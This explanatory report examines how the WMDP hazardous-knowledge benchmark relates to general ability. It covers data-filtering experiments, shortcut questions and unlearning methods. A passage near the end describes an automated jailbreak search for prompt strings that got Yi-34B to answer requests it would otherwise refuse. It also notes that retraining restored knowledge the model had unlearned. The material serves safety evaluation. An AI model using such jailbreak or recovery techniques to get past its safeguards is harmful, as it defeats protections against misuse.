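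When models write out their answers, refusals can lower their scores. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.63% of the biology questions and 0.45% of the cybersecurity questions. Answering all of them correctly would have raised its scores by about half a point, so refusals can't explain why it scored 9 points below Maverick in cybersecurity. Refusals matter more on harder tests. Reflection AI also used World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended research questions, and Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Beam scores 37.9% and ranks eighth among the 13 models if refusals count as errors, or 39.8% and sixth if they are left out.

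Small chat models could lose far more this way if they refuse often. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% in biology under likelihood scoring. If it had to write its answers, refused one question in ten at random, and had each refusal counted as an error, it would score about 66%. Its share of Grok 4.6's margin would drop from 74% to 63% with no change in its knowledge. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that models rarely refuse WMDP questions.

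Formatting can also lower scores. Maverick and CWM sometimes gave their choice in the wrong form, and Meta used another language model to recover it. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing until the team corrected for it. Prompt wording matters too. CWM's HPCT score ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% across the six system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) that Meta tried. Meta reports the best setting it found for each area, while most of the small models' scores come from a single fixed prompt, so part of any gap between the two groups reflects the effort put into testing.

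## Same size, different training data: the Deep Ignorance models

The comparisons so far can't fully separate the effect of a model's parameter count from the effect of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters in the same way, except that for some of them they filtered out documents related to biological threats. Filtering cut the WMDP-Bio score from 53% to about 40% and left scores on general tests almost unchanged.

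The team also found that three large models could answer nearly a third of the WMDP-Bio questions without seeing the question, so it built two stricter tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) later published a shorter version of the paper under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### How the filter worked

The team started from papers that Li and colleagues had collected while building WMDP. Of these, 24,453 cover subjects close to the biology questions, and they include papers behind the questions themselves. Another 66,360 cover general biology. From this collection the team built a filter with two stages:

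1. A blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers close to WMDP, then went through the list again and kept the terms relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped any term that appeared mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every training document and flagged those that contained at least two of the terms. It flagged about 8% of the main training text.
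2. A classifier. A small model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labeled documents, read each flagged document and estimated the probability that it concerned biological threats. The program discarded a document if any part of it scored above about 1%.

Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train one model. The two main combinations are called the "strong filter" and the "weak filter". The strong filter uses only the blocklist and discards everything flagged. The weak filter does the same for the main training text but adds the classifier for a shorter final phase of training, where it removes 5% of documents instead of 9%.

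Both combinations remove far more than they need to. On labeled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those related to biological threats, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were related. The discarded texts included a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI says it was surprised by how little this hurt performance on unrelated tests, and concludes that removing too little is the more common danger.

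Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more, half from web pages and half from a mix of scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following exercises. The filtered models reached the same total by going through the remaining text slightly more than once. According to EleutherAI's page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, every other setting was identical. Differences between the models therefore come from the missing documents or from chance variation between training runs.

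### Scores with and without the filter

The table gives accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio test and on four general tests. PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag measures how well it picks the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
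| Strong filter | 39.9% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

The filters lowered the biology score by 12 to 13 points, about three times the margin of error on the difference. The filtered models still scored above chance, by 54% and 58% as much as the unfiltered model. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter, slightly more than sampling error on a test of about 14,000 questions, and by 0.1 points with the weak one.

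The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is probably due to chance variation in training. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during the final training stage, so LAMBADA scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to biology.

The unfiltered model is weak for its size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. It scored 53%, about the same as Qwen 2.5 0.5B (51%), despite having 14 times as many parameters. Alibaba trained its models on about 33 times as many tokens, which seems to have made up for the difference in size.

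Most of the effect may come from a small, easily recognized part of the discarded text. The team trained another model on text filtered by a much more lenient classifier, which removed 0.9% of the main training documents and 2% of those in the final stage. The strong filter removed roughly nine times as many of the main training documents. On the two stricter tests described below, the leniently filtered model lost about 60% as many points as the strongly filtered one, though sampling error makes that figure uncertain.

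The filter may have removed practice in answering biology questions along with the biology itself, but that explains little or none of the drop in scores. The team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on 98,764 multiple-choice exercises, after running the blocklist over them. On WMDP-Bio without its shortcut questions, both models gained 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at 10 points.

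A more serious limitation is that the filter's blocklist came from the same collection of papers as the test questions. The experiment therefore shows how far a score can fall when a developer removes the subjects a test covers, but not that the filtered models would do equally badly on hazardous biology outside WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they took the benchmark as their target.

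The filtered models also stayed below the unfiltered one through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of papers from that collection. They could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions that the team generated from paper abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. A low WMDP score reflects the knowledge in a model's parameters, which matters less if the model can search the web.

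### Shortcut questions

Test writers often make the right option longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. Suppose a baking test offers "sugar", "salt", "steam, because it keeps the crust soft while the loaf expands" and "oil". Someone who never sees the question would still pick steam. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

To find questions that models can answer from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues showed three models only the four answer options. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right answer 54.7% of the time, Meta's Llama 4 Scout 51.4%, and OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, 50.1%. The team classed the 405 of 1,273 questions (31.8%) that all three models got right as shortcut questions. Memorized answers can't explain the result for Llama 3.3, because its training data end before WMDP appeared.

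The sorting is imperfect in both directions. Three models guessing at random would all be right on one question in 64, so up to about 20 of the 405 may be there by luck. Some questions with weaker hints remain among the other 868. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total of correct answers shows that Llama 3.3 picked the right option on 34% of the remaining questions without seeing the question, against 29% for Scout and 27% for OLMo. Those figures probably understate what a fourth model could do, because the team removed every question that all three got right.

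More importantly, shortcut questions may still require knowledge. If one option is a true statement about biology and the others are false, a model that knows the subject can often choose correctly without seeing the question. The filtered models can be used to test this, since removing biology papers from the training data shouldn't affect a model's ability to pick the longest option.

| Model | Shortcut questions (405) | Other questions (868) |
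|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 9 on the others. The filtered models kept half to two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on shortcut questions and about half on the rest. Much of the success on shortcut questions therefore seems to depend on knowledge that the filter removed. The filtered models still scored 24 to 32 points above chance on these questions. That is a rough upper limit on how much the wording alone helps, since these models still know some general biology.

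### Two stricter tests

The first of the team's two replacements, WMDP-Bio Robust, keeps the usual format and drops the 405 shortcut questions. The other, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, shows the model the question with one answer at a time and scores each answer separately, much as Rayeed and colleagues did with their drug questions. Scores are averaged over tokens to avoid penalizing long answers. Chance remains 25%, but the model can no longer compare the options, rule out the weak ones or notice that one is unusually detailed. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The team used OpenAI's o3 to identify these, removed 197 and kept the other 1,076. At least 208 shortcut questions are still in this set, but their hints should help much less when the options aren't shown together.

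| Filter on main training text | Filter on final stage | Without shortcut questions | No options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Lenient classifier | Lenient classifier | 38.0% | 29.4% |

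These scores come from EleutherAI's model page. They differ by up to 0.7 points from those in the previous table, which gives an idea of how repeatable the measurements are. The margins of error are about 3 points.

When no options were shown, the models trained with the three heavier filters scored at chance. When options were shown and shortcut questions were removed, the same models scored 9 to 10 points above chance. Either they retained a little knowledge that only appears when the options are visible, or they were good at ruling options out. The unfiltered model's training history is weak evidence for the second explanation. Its last training stage, which included a large set of instruction exercises with many multiple-choice questions, raised its score without shortcut questions from 38.3% to 43.0%. Its score with no options shown rose only from 36.1% to 36.3%. The rise of nearly 5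 points is barely larger than sampling error.

### Seven open models on the same tests

O'Brien and colleagues ran the stricter tests on six other open models as well. "Instruct" marks the chat version of a model.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Without shortcut questions | No options shown | Loss, first to last test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Deep Ignorance (6.9B) | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 16 |
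| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% | 26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% | 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% | 26 |

The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scores lowest on the full test, which is partly why it loses the fewest points when the answer options are removed.

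OLMo 2 7B has almost the same number of parameters and scores about 15 points higher, both on the full test and with shortcut questions removed. Its lead shrinks to 7 points when no answer options are shown. The chat-trained Instruct version scores 1 point lower than the base model on the full test and 2 points higher with no options, but both differences are within sampling error.

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score on every test except the one with no options shown. Its 72.4% on the full test is close to the 73% that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, so the two teams' scores are probably comparable. Tulu 3 8B is the Allen Institute's chat version of the same Llama model. It scores 3 points lower than Meta's version on the full test and 4 points higher with no options shown. Both gaps are within sampling error, so the reversal may not be real.

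The Gemma 3 scores supply some of the missing results for newer small models. Google's 4-billion-parameter model scores 61% to 64% on the full test, no better than the 66% Llama 3.2 3B scored in the FAR.AI tests. The base version beats the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model by 8 points on the full test, but the two tie when no options are shown.

Dropping the shortcut questions lowers every model's score by 8 to 10 points but leaves all seven in the same order, so the public test ranks small models about as well as the version without shortcuts. Hiding the answer options lowers scores by 16 to 26 points and changes the order of several models with adjacent ranks.

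### Do small models still keep most hazardous knowledge?

On the full test, Llama 3.1 8B reaches about 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's margin over chance, which is the strongest basis for saying that small models keep most hazardous knowledge. Under the guessing assumption behind the above-chance share, its scores mean that it knows the answer to 63% of all the questions, 53% of those without shortcuts, and 28% when it sees no answer options. The estimate therefore falls by more than half between the full test and the version without options, although the model's parameters are the same.

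Calculating a share also requires the larger model's score, but O'Brien and colleagues publish no such scores for models above 8 billion parameters. For the questions without shortcuts, we can estimate it from the full-test score. Llama 3.1 405B scored 85% on the full test, or about 1,082 right answers. At most 405 of those were on shortcut questions, so it got at least 677 of the other 868 right, or 78%. If it got only 361 shortcut questions right, as the 8-billion-parameter model did, its score on the rest would be 83%. The table includes estimates made the same way for Grok 4.6, which scored 90.0% on the full test.

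| Larger model | Llama 3.1 8B's share, all questions | Llama 3.1 8B's share, without shortcut questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 68% to 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 73% | 61% to 66% |

Removing the shortcuts therefore lowers the small model's share of the larger model's margin by 4 to 12 points, but the share is still well over half. The calculation mixes scores from different teams and assumes that the larger model does at least as well on shortcut questions as the small one, which seems safe.

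This kind of arithmetic doesn't work without the answer options, because the format changes every answer. If Llama 3.1 405B also lost 26 points, it would score 59% and the small model's share would be 63%. If it lost only 10 points, it would score 75% and the share would be 43%. The share can't be lower than 28%, which is what it would be if Llama 3.1 405B had a perfect score.

The only evidence on which of these is closer to the truth comes from smaller models. Gemma 3 4B has 76% of Llama 3.1 8B's margin on the full test, 69% without shortcut questions, and 52% with no options shown. For its chat version, the figures are 82%, 72%, and 62%. In both cases, the decline from the first test to the last is only slightly larger than sampling error, and the models come from two developers with different training data. The decline does match the pattern on the practical laboratory questions, where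 weaker models fell further behind stronger ones than they did on WMDP-Bio.

Hiding the options may also understate small models' knowledge. A model can have learned a fact and still give a higher probability to a wrong answer that uses more common words. So 28% probably underestimates Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge, and 63% probably overestimates it.

The claim can stay if it is reworded. Small models recognize most of the right answers that large models recognize, with or without shortcuts. It is unknown whether they can produce most of those answers without seeing the options, but this would be easy to test by running the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the version with no options.

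The models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including the filtered ones, scored from 40% to 72% on the full test. That 32-point range is wider than the 28-point gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models. How much hazardous knowledge a small model retains depends heavily on its training data and how long it was trained.

### The same data at five sizes

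Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, ran the reverse experiment, keeping the data fixed and changing only the size. He trained five Romanian language models, with 160 million, 560 million, 1.5 billion, 3.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, on the same stream of 131 billion tokens. The models have no WMDP scores, so the results concern general knowledge and can only suggest how hazardous knowledge would vary with size.

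Rotaru reports that factual and cultural knowledge grows substantially with model size. On the Romania questions in a 1,000-question quiz, the 3.2-billion-parameter model scored 67.4% and the 6-billion-parameter model 69.9%, a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The 2.5-point gap is within sampling error for a quiz of this length, so these two scores are weak evidence of the rate across the whole family.

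Other developers' models did much worse on the same questions, whatever their size. LLMic, a bilingual Romanian and English model with 3 billion parameters, scored 55.2%. RoLlama2, a 7-billion-parameter model that a Romanian project adapted from Meta's Llama 2, scored 53.1%, 14 points below the 3.2-billion-parameter Neurograf model. Rotaru cautions that these comparisons are not controlled, since the models differ in more than their training text. Still, the 14-point gap is far larger than the gain from nearly doubling the size within his own model family.

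Because the data are held fixed, the 6-billion-parameter model was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter and the 160-million-parameter model on about 820. A larger model with so little text per parameter probably learns less than it could, so this comparison may understate the benefit of size. Rotaru estimates that the best parameter count grows roughly as the 0.42 power of the available computing. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the computing would do best with a model about 2.6 times larger, trained on about 3.8 times as much text.

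The two experiments show that larger models learn more from the same text. Among models of the same size, removing 8% of the training documents can almost completely erase knowledge of one subject without affecting the rest. More parameters help a model retain what is in its training text, but they can't supply facts that the text lacks.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text, which shows how size and training data interact. They chose medicine because models this small know too little about dangerous subjects to measure. In one version they discarded whole documents, and in another they removed only the medical words and phrases.

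The damage from filtering was measured as the cut in training compute that would make an unfiltered model predict medical text equally badly. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

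Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, because a filtered model improves at medicine more slowly with size than an unfiltered one. If the same held for WMDP-Bio, the steep climb at the small end of the Llama and Qwen curves would be partly due to their training text, and careful filtering could flatten it.

That remains a guess for hazardous biology at the sizes people use. Rathi and Radford's largest model is at the bottom of the small-model range, and their exam results cover only that size. O'Brien and colleagues trained at a single size and list the effect of scale as future work. Settling the question would take filtered and unfiltered models at three or four sizes between 1 and 10 billion parameters, scored on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options.

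## Do the scores track general knowledge?

WMDP scores rise with model size, but so do scores on most tests of knowledge. For unaltered models, MMLU scores predict WMDP scores well, so WMDP is mostly a second measure of general knowledge. Among the models compared below, the predictions are accurate to within about 3 points in biology. They fail badly when a developer has deliberately removed hazardous knowledge, and those are the cases in which WMDP adds information beyond MMLU.

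### Ranking models by general ability

The broadest evidence comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a general improvement in a model as an improvement in safety. To find out which safety tests allow this, they checked how closely each test's ranking of models matches a ranking by general ability. Several of them, including Hendrycks, had also worked on WMDP. The method has five steps:

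1. They ran 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability. These include MMLU, medical exam questions (MedQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA).
2. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and the same spread. Otherwise a test with widely scattered scores would have counted for more than the others.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the twelve results on which the models differ most. That sum is a model's capabilities score, and it captures 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
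4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety test, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated rankings give about 0%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%.
5. They repeated the fourth step with training compute in place of the capabilities score, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

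The capabilities scores run from −7.56 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large mixture-of-experts model from Mistral AI. A score near zero is about average for this group. The method compares only rankings, so the flattening of biology scores near the top of the scale has little effect on it.

| WMDP part | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
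|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

The WMDP correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher number means a safer model. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly therefore gets a lower safety score. In terms of ordinary accuracy, the correlations are positive, so more capable models tend to answer more WMDP questions correctly.

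### How strong is a correlation of 87.5%?

For comparison, Ren and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 67.5% between ordinary capability tests. They also cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that cover much the same material. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

By that measure, WMDP correlates more strongly with general ability than two typical capability tests do with each other. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, though, because the 67.5% is for pairs of single tests, while the WMDP figures are for a single test against a combination of twelve. Combining tests averages out their individual quirks, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

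A fairer comparison uses the twelve tests' correlations with the capabilities score, which average 83% and range from 61.5% for a set of competition mathematics problems to 89.7% for MedQA. WMDP-Bio's correlation is 87.5% and MMLU's is 83.2%, so WMDP-Bio matches the ranking by general ability slightly better, even though MMLU is part of the capabilities score. With only 26 models, the true figure for WMDP-Bio could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%, so its lead over MMLU means little. Still, these correlations do not distinguish WMDP from an ordinary capability test.

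Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tests like WMDP are "not prone to safetywashing". A bigger model gets a worse WMDP safety score, so its developer can't use the score to pass it off as safer. That doesn't show that WMDP measures something distinct from general ability, and a strong negative correlation is as much evidence against that as a strong positive one. The paper uses the term "jangle fallacy" for the error of assuming that two measures differ because they have different names.

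### The same check on small models only

The 26 models range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and a range that wide could produce a high correlation by itself. Nine of them have about 1 to 10 billion parameters and have WMDP scores in the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues. The table lists these nine from least to most capable.

| Model | Capabilities score | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
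| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | −4.54 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | −4.07 | 48.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | −3.44 | 59.1% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | −2.33 | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.86 | 55.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | −1.15 | 66.4% | 40.6% |
| Yi 6B | −0.67 | 65.0% | about 44% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.72 | 65.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | about 73% | about 46% |

Spearman's formula uses *d*, the difference between a model's two ranks, and *n*, the number of models:

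rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Llama 2 7B, for example, ranks fifth from the bottom in capabilities and third from the bottom in biology, so its *d* is 2 and its squared difference adds 4 to the sum. For biology, the nine models' squared differences add up to 12, and the correlation is 1 − 72 ÷ 720, or 90%. For cybersecurity they add up to 18, which gives 85%. Both results are close to what Ren and colleagues found across all 26 models, but with only nine models they are uncertain, and the biology correlation could plausibly be as low as 60%.

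These nine models still vary about fivefold in size. Keeping only the six with about 6 to 8.5 billion parameters nearly removes size as a factor, and the correlation among them is 77% in both subjects. Six models are too few to rule out chance, and three of them have biology scores within 1.4 points of each other, so the order of those three is nearly arbitrary. Still, the result suggests that WMDP scores follow general ability even among models of about the same size.

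Llama 2 7B fits the pattern least well. It is more capable than Qwen 1.5 4B by this measure, but it scores 4 points lower in biology and 3 points lower in cybersecurity. Meta's chat training may have left it poor at choosing an answer letter, which would lower its score more on WMDP than on capability tests that require a number or the next words of a passage.

### MMLU and WMDP side by side

Most developers publish MMLU scores, so MMLU is the most practical general test to compare with WMDP. The next table pairs the two for eight unaltered models. Li and colleagues report both scores for Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller relative of Mixtral 8x22B. For the two Llama models, the MMLU scores come from Meta and the WMDP scores from Dombrowski and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B v0.3, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their own unfiltered Deep Ignorance model.

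The two "difference" columns show how far each model is from the straight line that best fits all the models, in points.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | Difference, biology | WMDP-Cyber | Difference, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, unfiltered | 44.9% | 52.8% | −1 | not tested | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.3% | 57% | 0 | 36% | −1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% | 63.7% | −1 | 44.0% | +2 |
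| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59.6% | 67.5% | +2 | 41.5% | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.2% | 74.8% | +3 | 52.0% | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 73% | 0 | 46% | −2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6% | 75.3% | 0 | 49.7% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 82.2% | −2 | 55.3% | −1 |

The lines are:

WMDP-Bio ≈ 19.2 + 0.777 × MMLU

WMDP-Cyber ≈ 10.0 + 0.553 × MMLU

The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, is 0.99 for biology and 0.94 for cybersecurity. Both values were almost bound to be high, because any two quantities that grow with model size will correlate across models of very different sizes. In the Llama 3 family, scores in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry all rise from each size to the next, and so does the size of the download. Download size therefore has a perfect rank correlation with the biology score, even though it does not measure knowledge of biology.

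In biology, no model is more than 3 points off the line, which is about what sampling error would produce. In cybersecurity, Mixtral 8x7B scores 4 points above the line, nearly twice its margin of error of 2.2 points. That gap may be partly due to prompting, because the teams did not all use the same prompts, and this could move an MMLU score by a point or two.

Qwen 2.5 can test the lines because it was not used to fit them. The comparison is approximate, since the Qwen team reported results on MMLU-redux, the corrected version of MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 75.4% on it. From that score, the lines predict 78% in biology and 52% in cybersecurity, and Dombrowski and colleagues measured 75% and 53%. The half-billion-parameter model scored 45.1% before chat training. From that score, the lines predict 54% and 35%, and the measured scores are 51% and 34%.

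Comparing scores from different teams can be misleading. After chat training, the smallest Qwen model did no better than guessing on MMLU-redux. Its higher WMDP-Bio score is more likely due to the two teams scoring answers differently than to the model specializing in hazardous biology.

The lines are also unreliable for very weak models. A model that guessed on MMLU would score 25%, and the biology line predicts that it would score 39% on WMDP-Bio, when it should also score about 25% there. The true relationship must bend downward somewhere below the weakest model in the table.

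Similar models can also differ widely even when the correlation across a wide range is high. The models matched with Phi-3-mini, for example, have a 13-point spread in biology. General ability predicts whether a model will score nearer 50% or 80%, but it predicts much less well which of two similar models will score higher. Phi-2 is the clearest exception among the ordinary small models, with its shortfall of 4 to 5 points.

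Li and colleagues' results for their four models suggest that, at least in biology, the MMLU subjects closest to WMDP do not predict WMDP scores better than the overall MMLU score does.

| Model | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | WMDP-Bio | MMLU computer security | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50.0% | 82.6% | 74.8% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
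| Yi-34B | 57.2% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 84.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 58.2% | 93.9% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and Zephyr-7B score almost the same on MMLU virology, although GPT-4 leads by 18 points on WMDP-Bio. The four models rank in the same order on MMLU college biology as on WMDP-Bio. Each of these MMLU subjects has fewer than 200 questions, so a single score can be off by 5 to 10 points, and some virology questions may have wrong official answers. The overall MMLU score, which covers about 14,000 questions, is the steadier predictor.

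### Removing hazardous knowledge on purpose

All these models learned whatever their training text contained, and nobody then tried to take part of it away. Li and colleagues did exactly that with a method they call Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It acts on a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next as it processes text. Training pursues two goals at once:

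- **Forgetting.** When the model reads a passage on a hazardous subject, training pushes its hidden states toward a fixed random list of numbers, scaled up to be unusually large. Later layers then have trouble making sense of what they receive.
- **Retaining.** When the model reads ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, training penalizes any change from the hidden states of the original model.

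Training minimizes the forgetting error plus a weight times the retaining error, and the weight was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. The method changes the parameters of only three layers. It doesn't use the WMDP questions, but its biology passages come from the papers that the question writers drew on, and its cybersecurity passages come from GitHub pages on related topics.

The next table shows three models before and after unlearning. The "expected" columns give the score that the lines above predict from each model's MMLU score after unlearning.

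| Model | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | Expected, biology | WMDP-Cyber | Expected, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% → 57.1% | 63.7% → 31.2% | 64% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 42% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.2% → 67.1% | 74.8% → 34.0% | 71% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 47% |
| Yi-34B | 72.6% → 70.6% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 49% |

After unlearning, all three models are 32 to 43 points below the line in biology and 13 to 20 below it in cybersecurity. The unaltered models were at most 3 points from the line in biology and 4 in cybersecurity. Unlearning barely changed the three models' MMLU scores.

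The result for Zephyr-7B is stable across versions of the paper. The first version used the larger release of the questions and an earlier form of the method, which steered hidden states in a chosen direction instead of a random one. There, the model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology, from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. Li and colleagues later found that the method worked by making the hidden states larger, and that the direction hardly mattered.

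Chemistry is a check that the damage from unlearning is specific to the targeted subjects. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on WMDP-Chem both before and after unlearning.

Overall MMLU changed little, but scores fell more in subjects close to the targeted knowledge. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology fell by 5 points and college computer science by only 1. Virology and computer security make up about 270 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, so losing about 65 right answers there lowers the overall score by only half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes too much, including introductory knowledge that students and defenders need.

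### Telling removal apart from general damage

A model that has become worse at everything will score low on WMDP, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a developer removed hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, and comparing the WMDP-Bio score with the one expected from MMLU shows what each method did. MT-Bench tests conversation, with GPT-4 grading the model's replies, and higher scores are better.

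| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | Expected, biology | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 63.7% | 64% | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 44.7% | 59.5% | 54% | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 43.8% | 59% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 40.7% | 50.2% | 51% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 57.1% | 31.2% | 64% | 7.10 |

SSD, which weakens the parameters that seem to matter most for the unwanted text, cut the biology score by 13.5 points, but it also cut MMLU by 17 points. The resulting biology score is almost exactly what an ordinary model with such a low MMLU score would get, so in effect SSD made the model worse across the board. LLMU did worse still, removing more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge. SCRUB removed biology knowledge selectively, leaving the score 15 points below the expected one, but it also left the model almost unable to hold a conversation. Only RMU achieved a large selective drop with little other damage. Telling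 these four outcomes apart requires both WMDP and MMLU.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are another case of deliberate removal, this time before training. They score about 13 points below the biology line.

### What survives unlearning

The WMDP score can also fall without the knowledge being gone for good. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in three ways, with mixed results:

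- **Reading the hidden states.** They trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to pick out the right answer from the model's internal numbers, then tried it on the other half. It did only slightly better than chance, so the knowledge was not sitting intact behind a refusal.
- **Attacking the prompt.** They used an automated search for strings of text that make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Against the original Yi-34B the search succeeded in under 50 steps. Against the unlearned version it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. They tried only one prompt from each subject.
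- **Retraining.** They unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral 7B v0.1, then trained the model further on the same cybersecurity text that they had used for unlearning. Its WMDP-Cyber score recovered.

The retraining result matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Li and colleagues write that their method may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. A low WMDP score on an open-weight model that has undergone unlearning is therefore good evidence that its developer intervened, but weaker evidence that the model will still lack the knowledge after retraining.

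### Is WMDP redundant?

For ordinary small models, a WMDP score is nearly a measure of general knowledge. MMLU scores predict their WMDP-Bio scores to within a few points, and in Ren and colleagues' data WMDP behaves like one more test of general ability. A low WMDP score for an unaltered 1-billion-parameter model therefore mostly reflects how little the model knows in general. Cybersecurity scores may reflect slightly more than general knowledge, because their fit to MMLU is looser and Qwen 2.5 did better relative to Llama 3 in cybersecurity than in biology.

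The case for keeping WMDP is that the correlation between its scores and general knowledge describes only the models studied. The 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' study were all trained to be generally useful, and none had undergone the kind of unlearning that Li and colleagues tested. In such models, hazardous and general knowledge rise together because models learn both from the same web text and scientific papers. Filtering that text or making a model unlearn a subject breaks the link, and only a test of the subject itself will show this.

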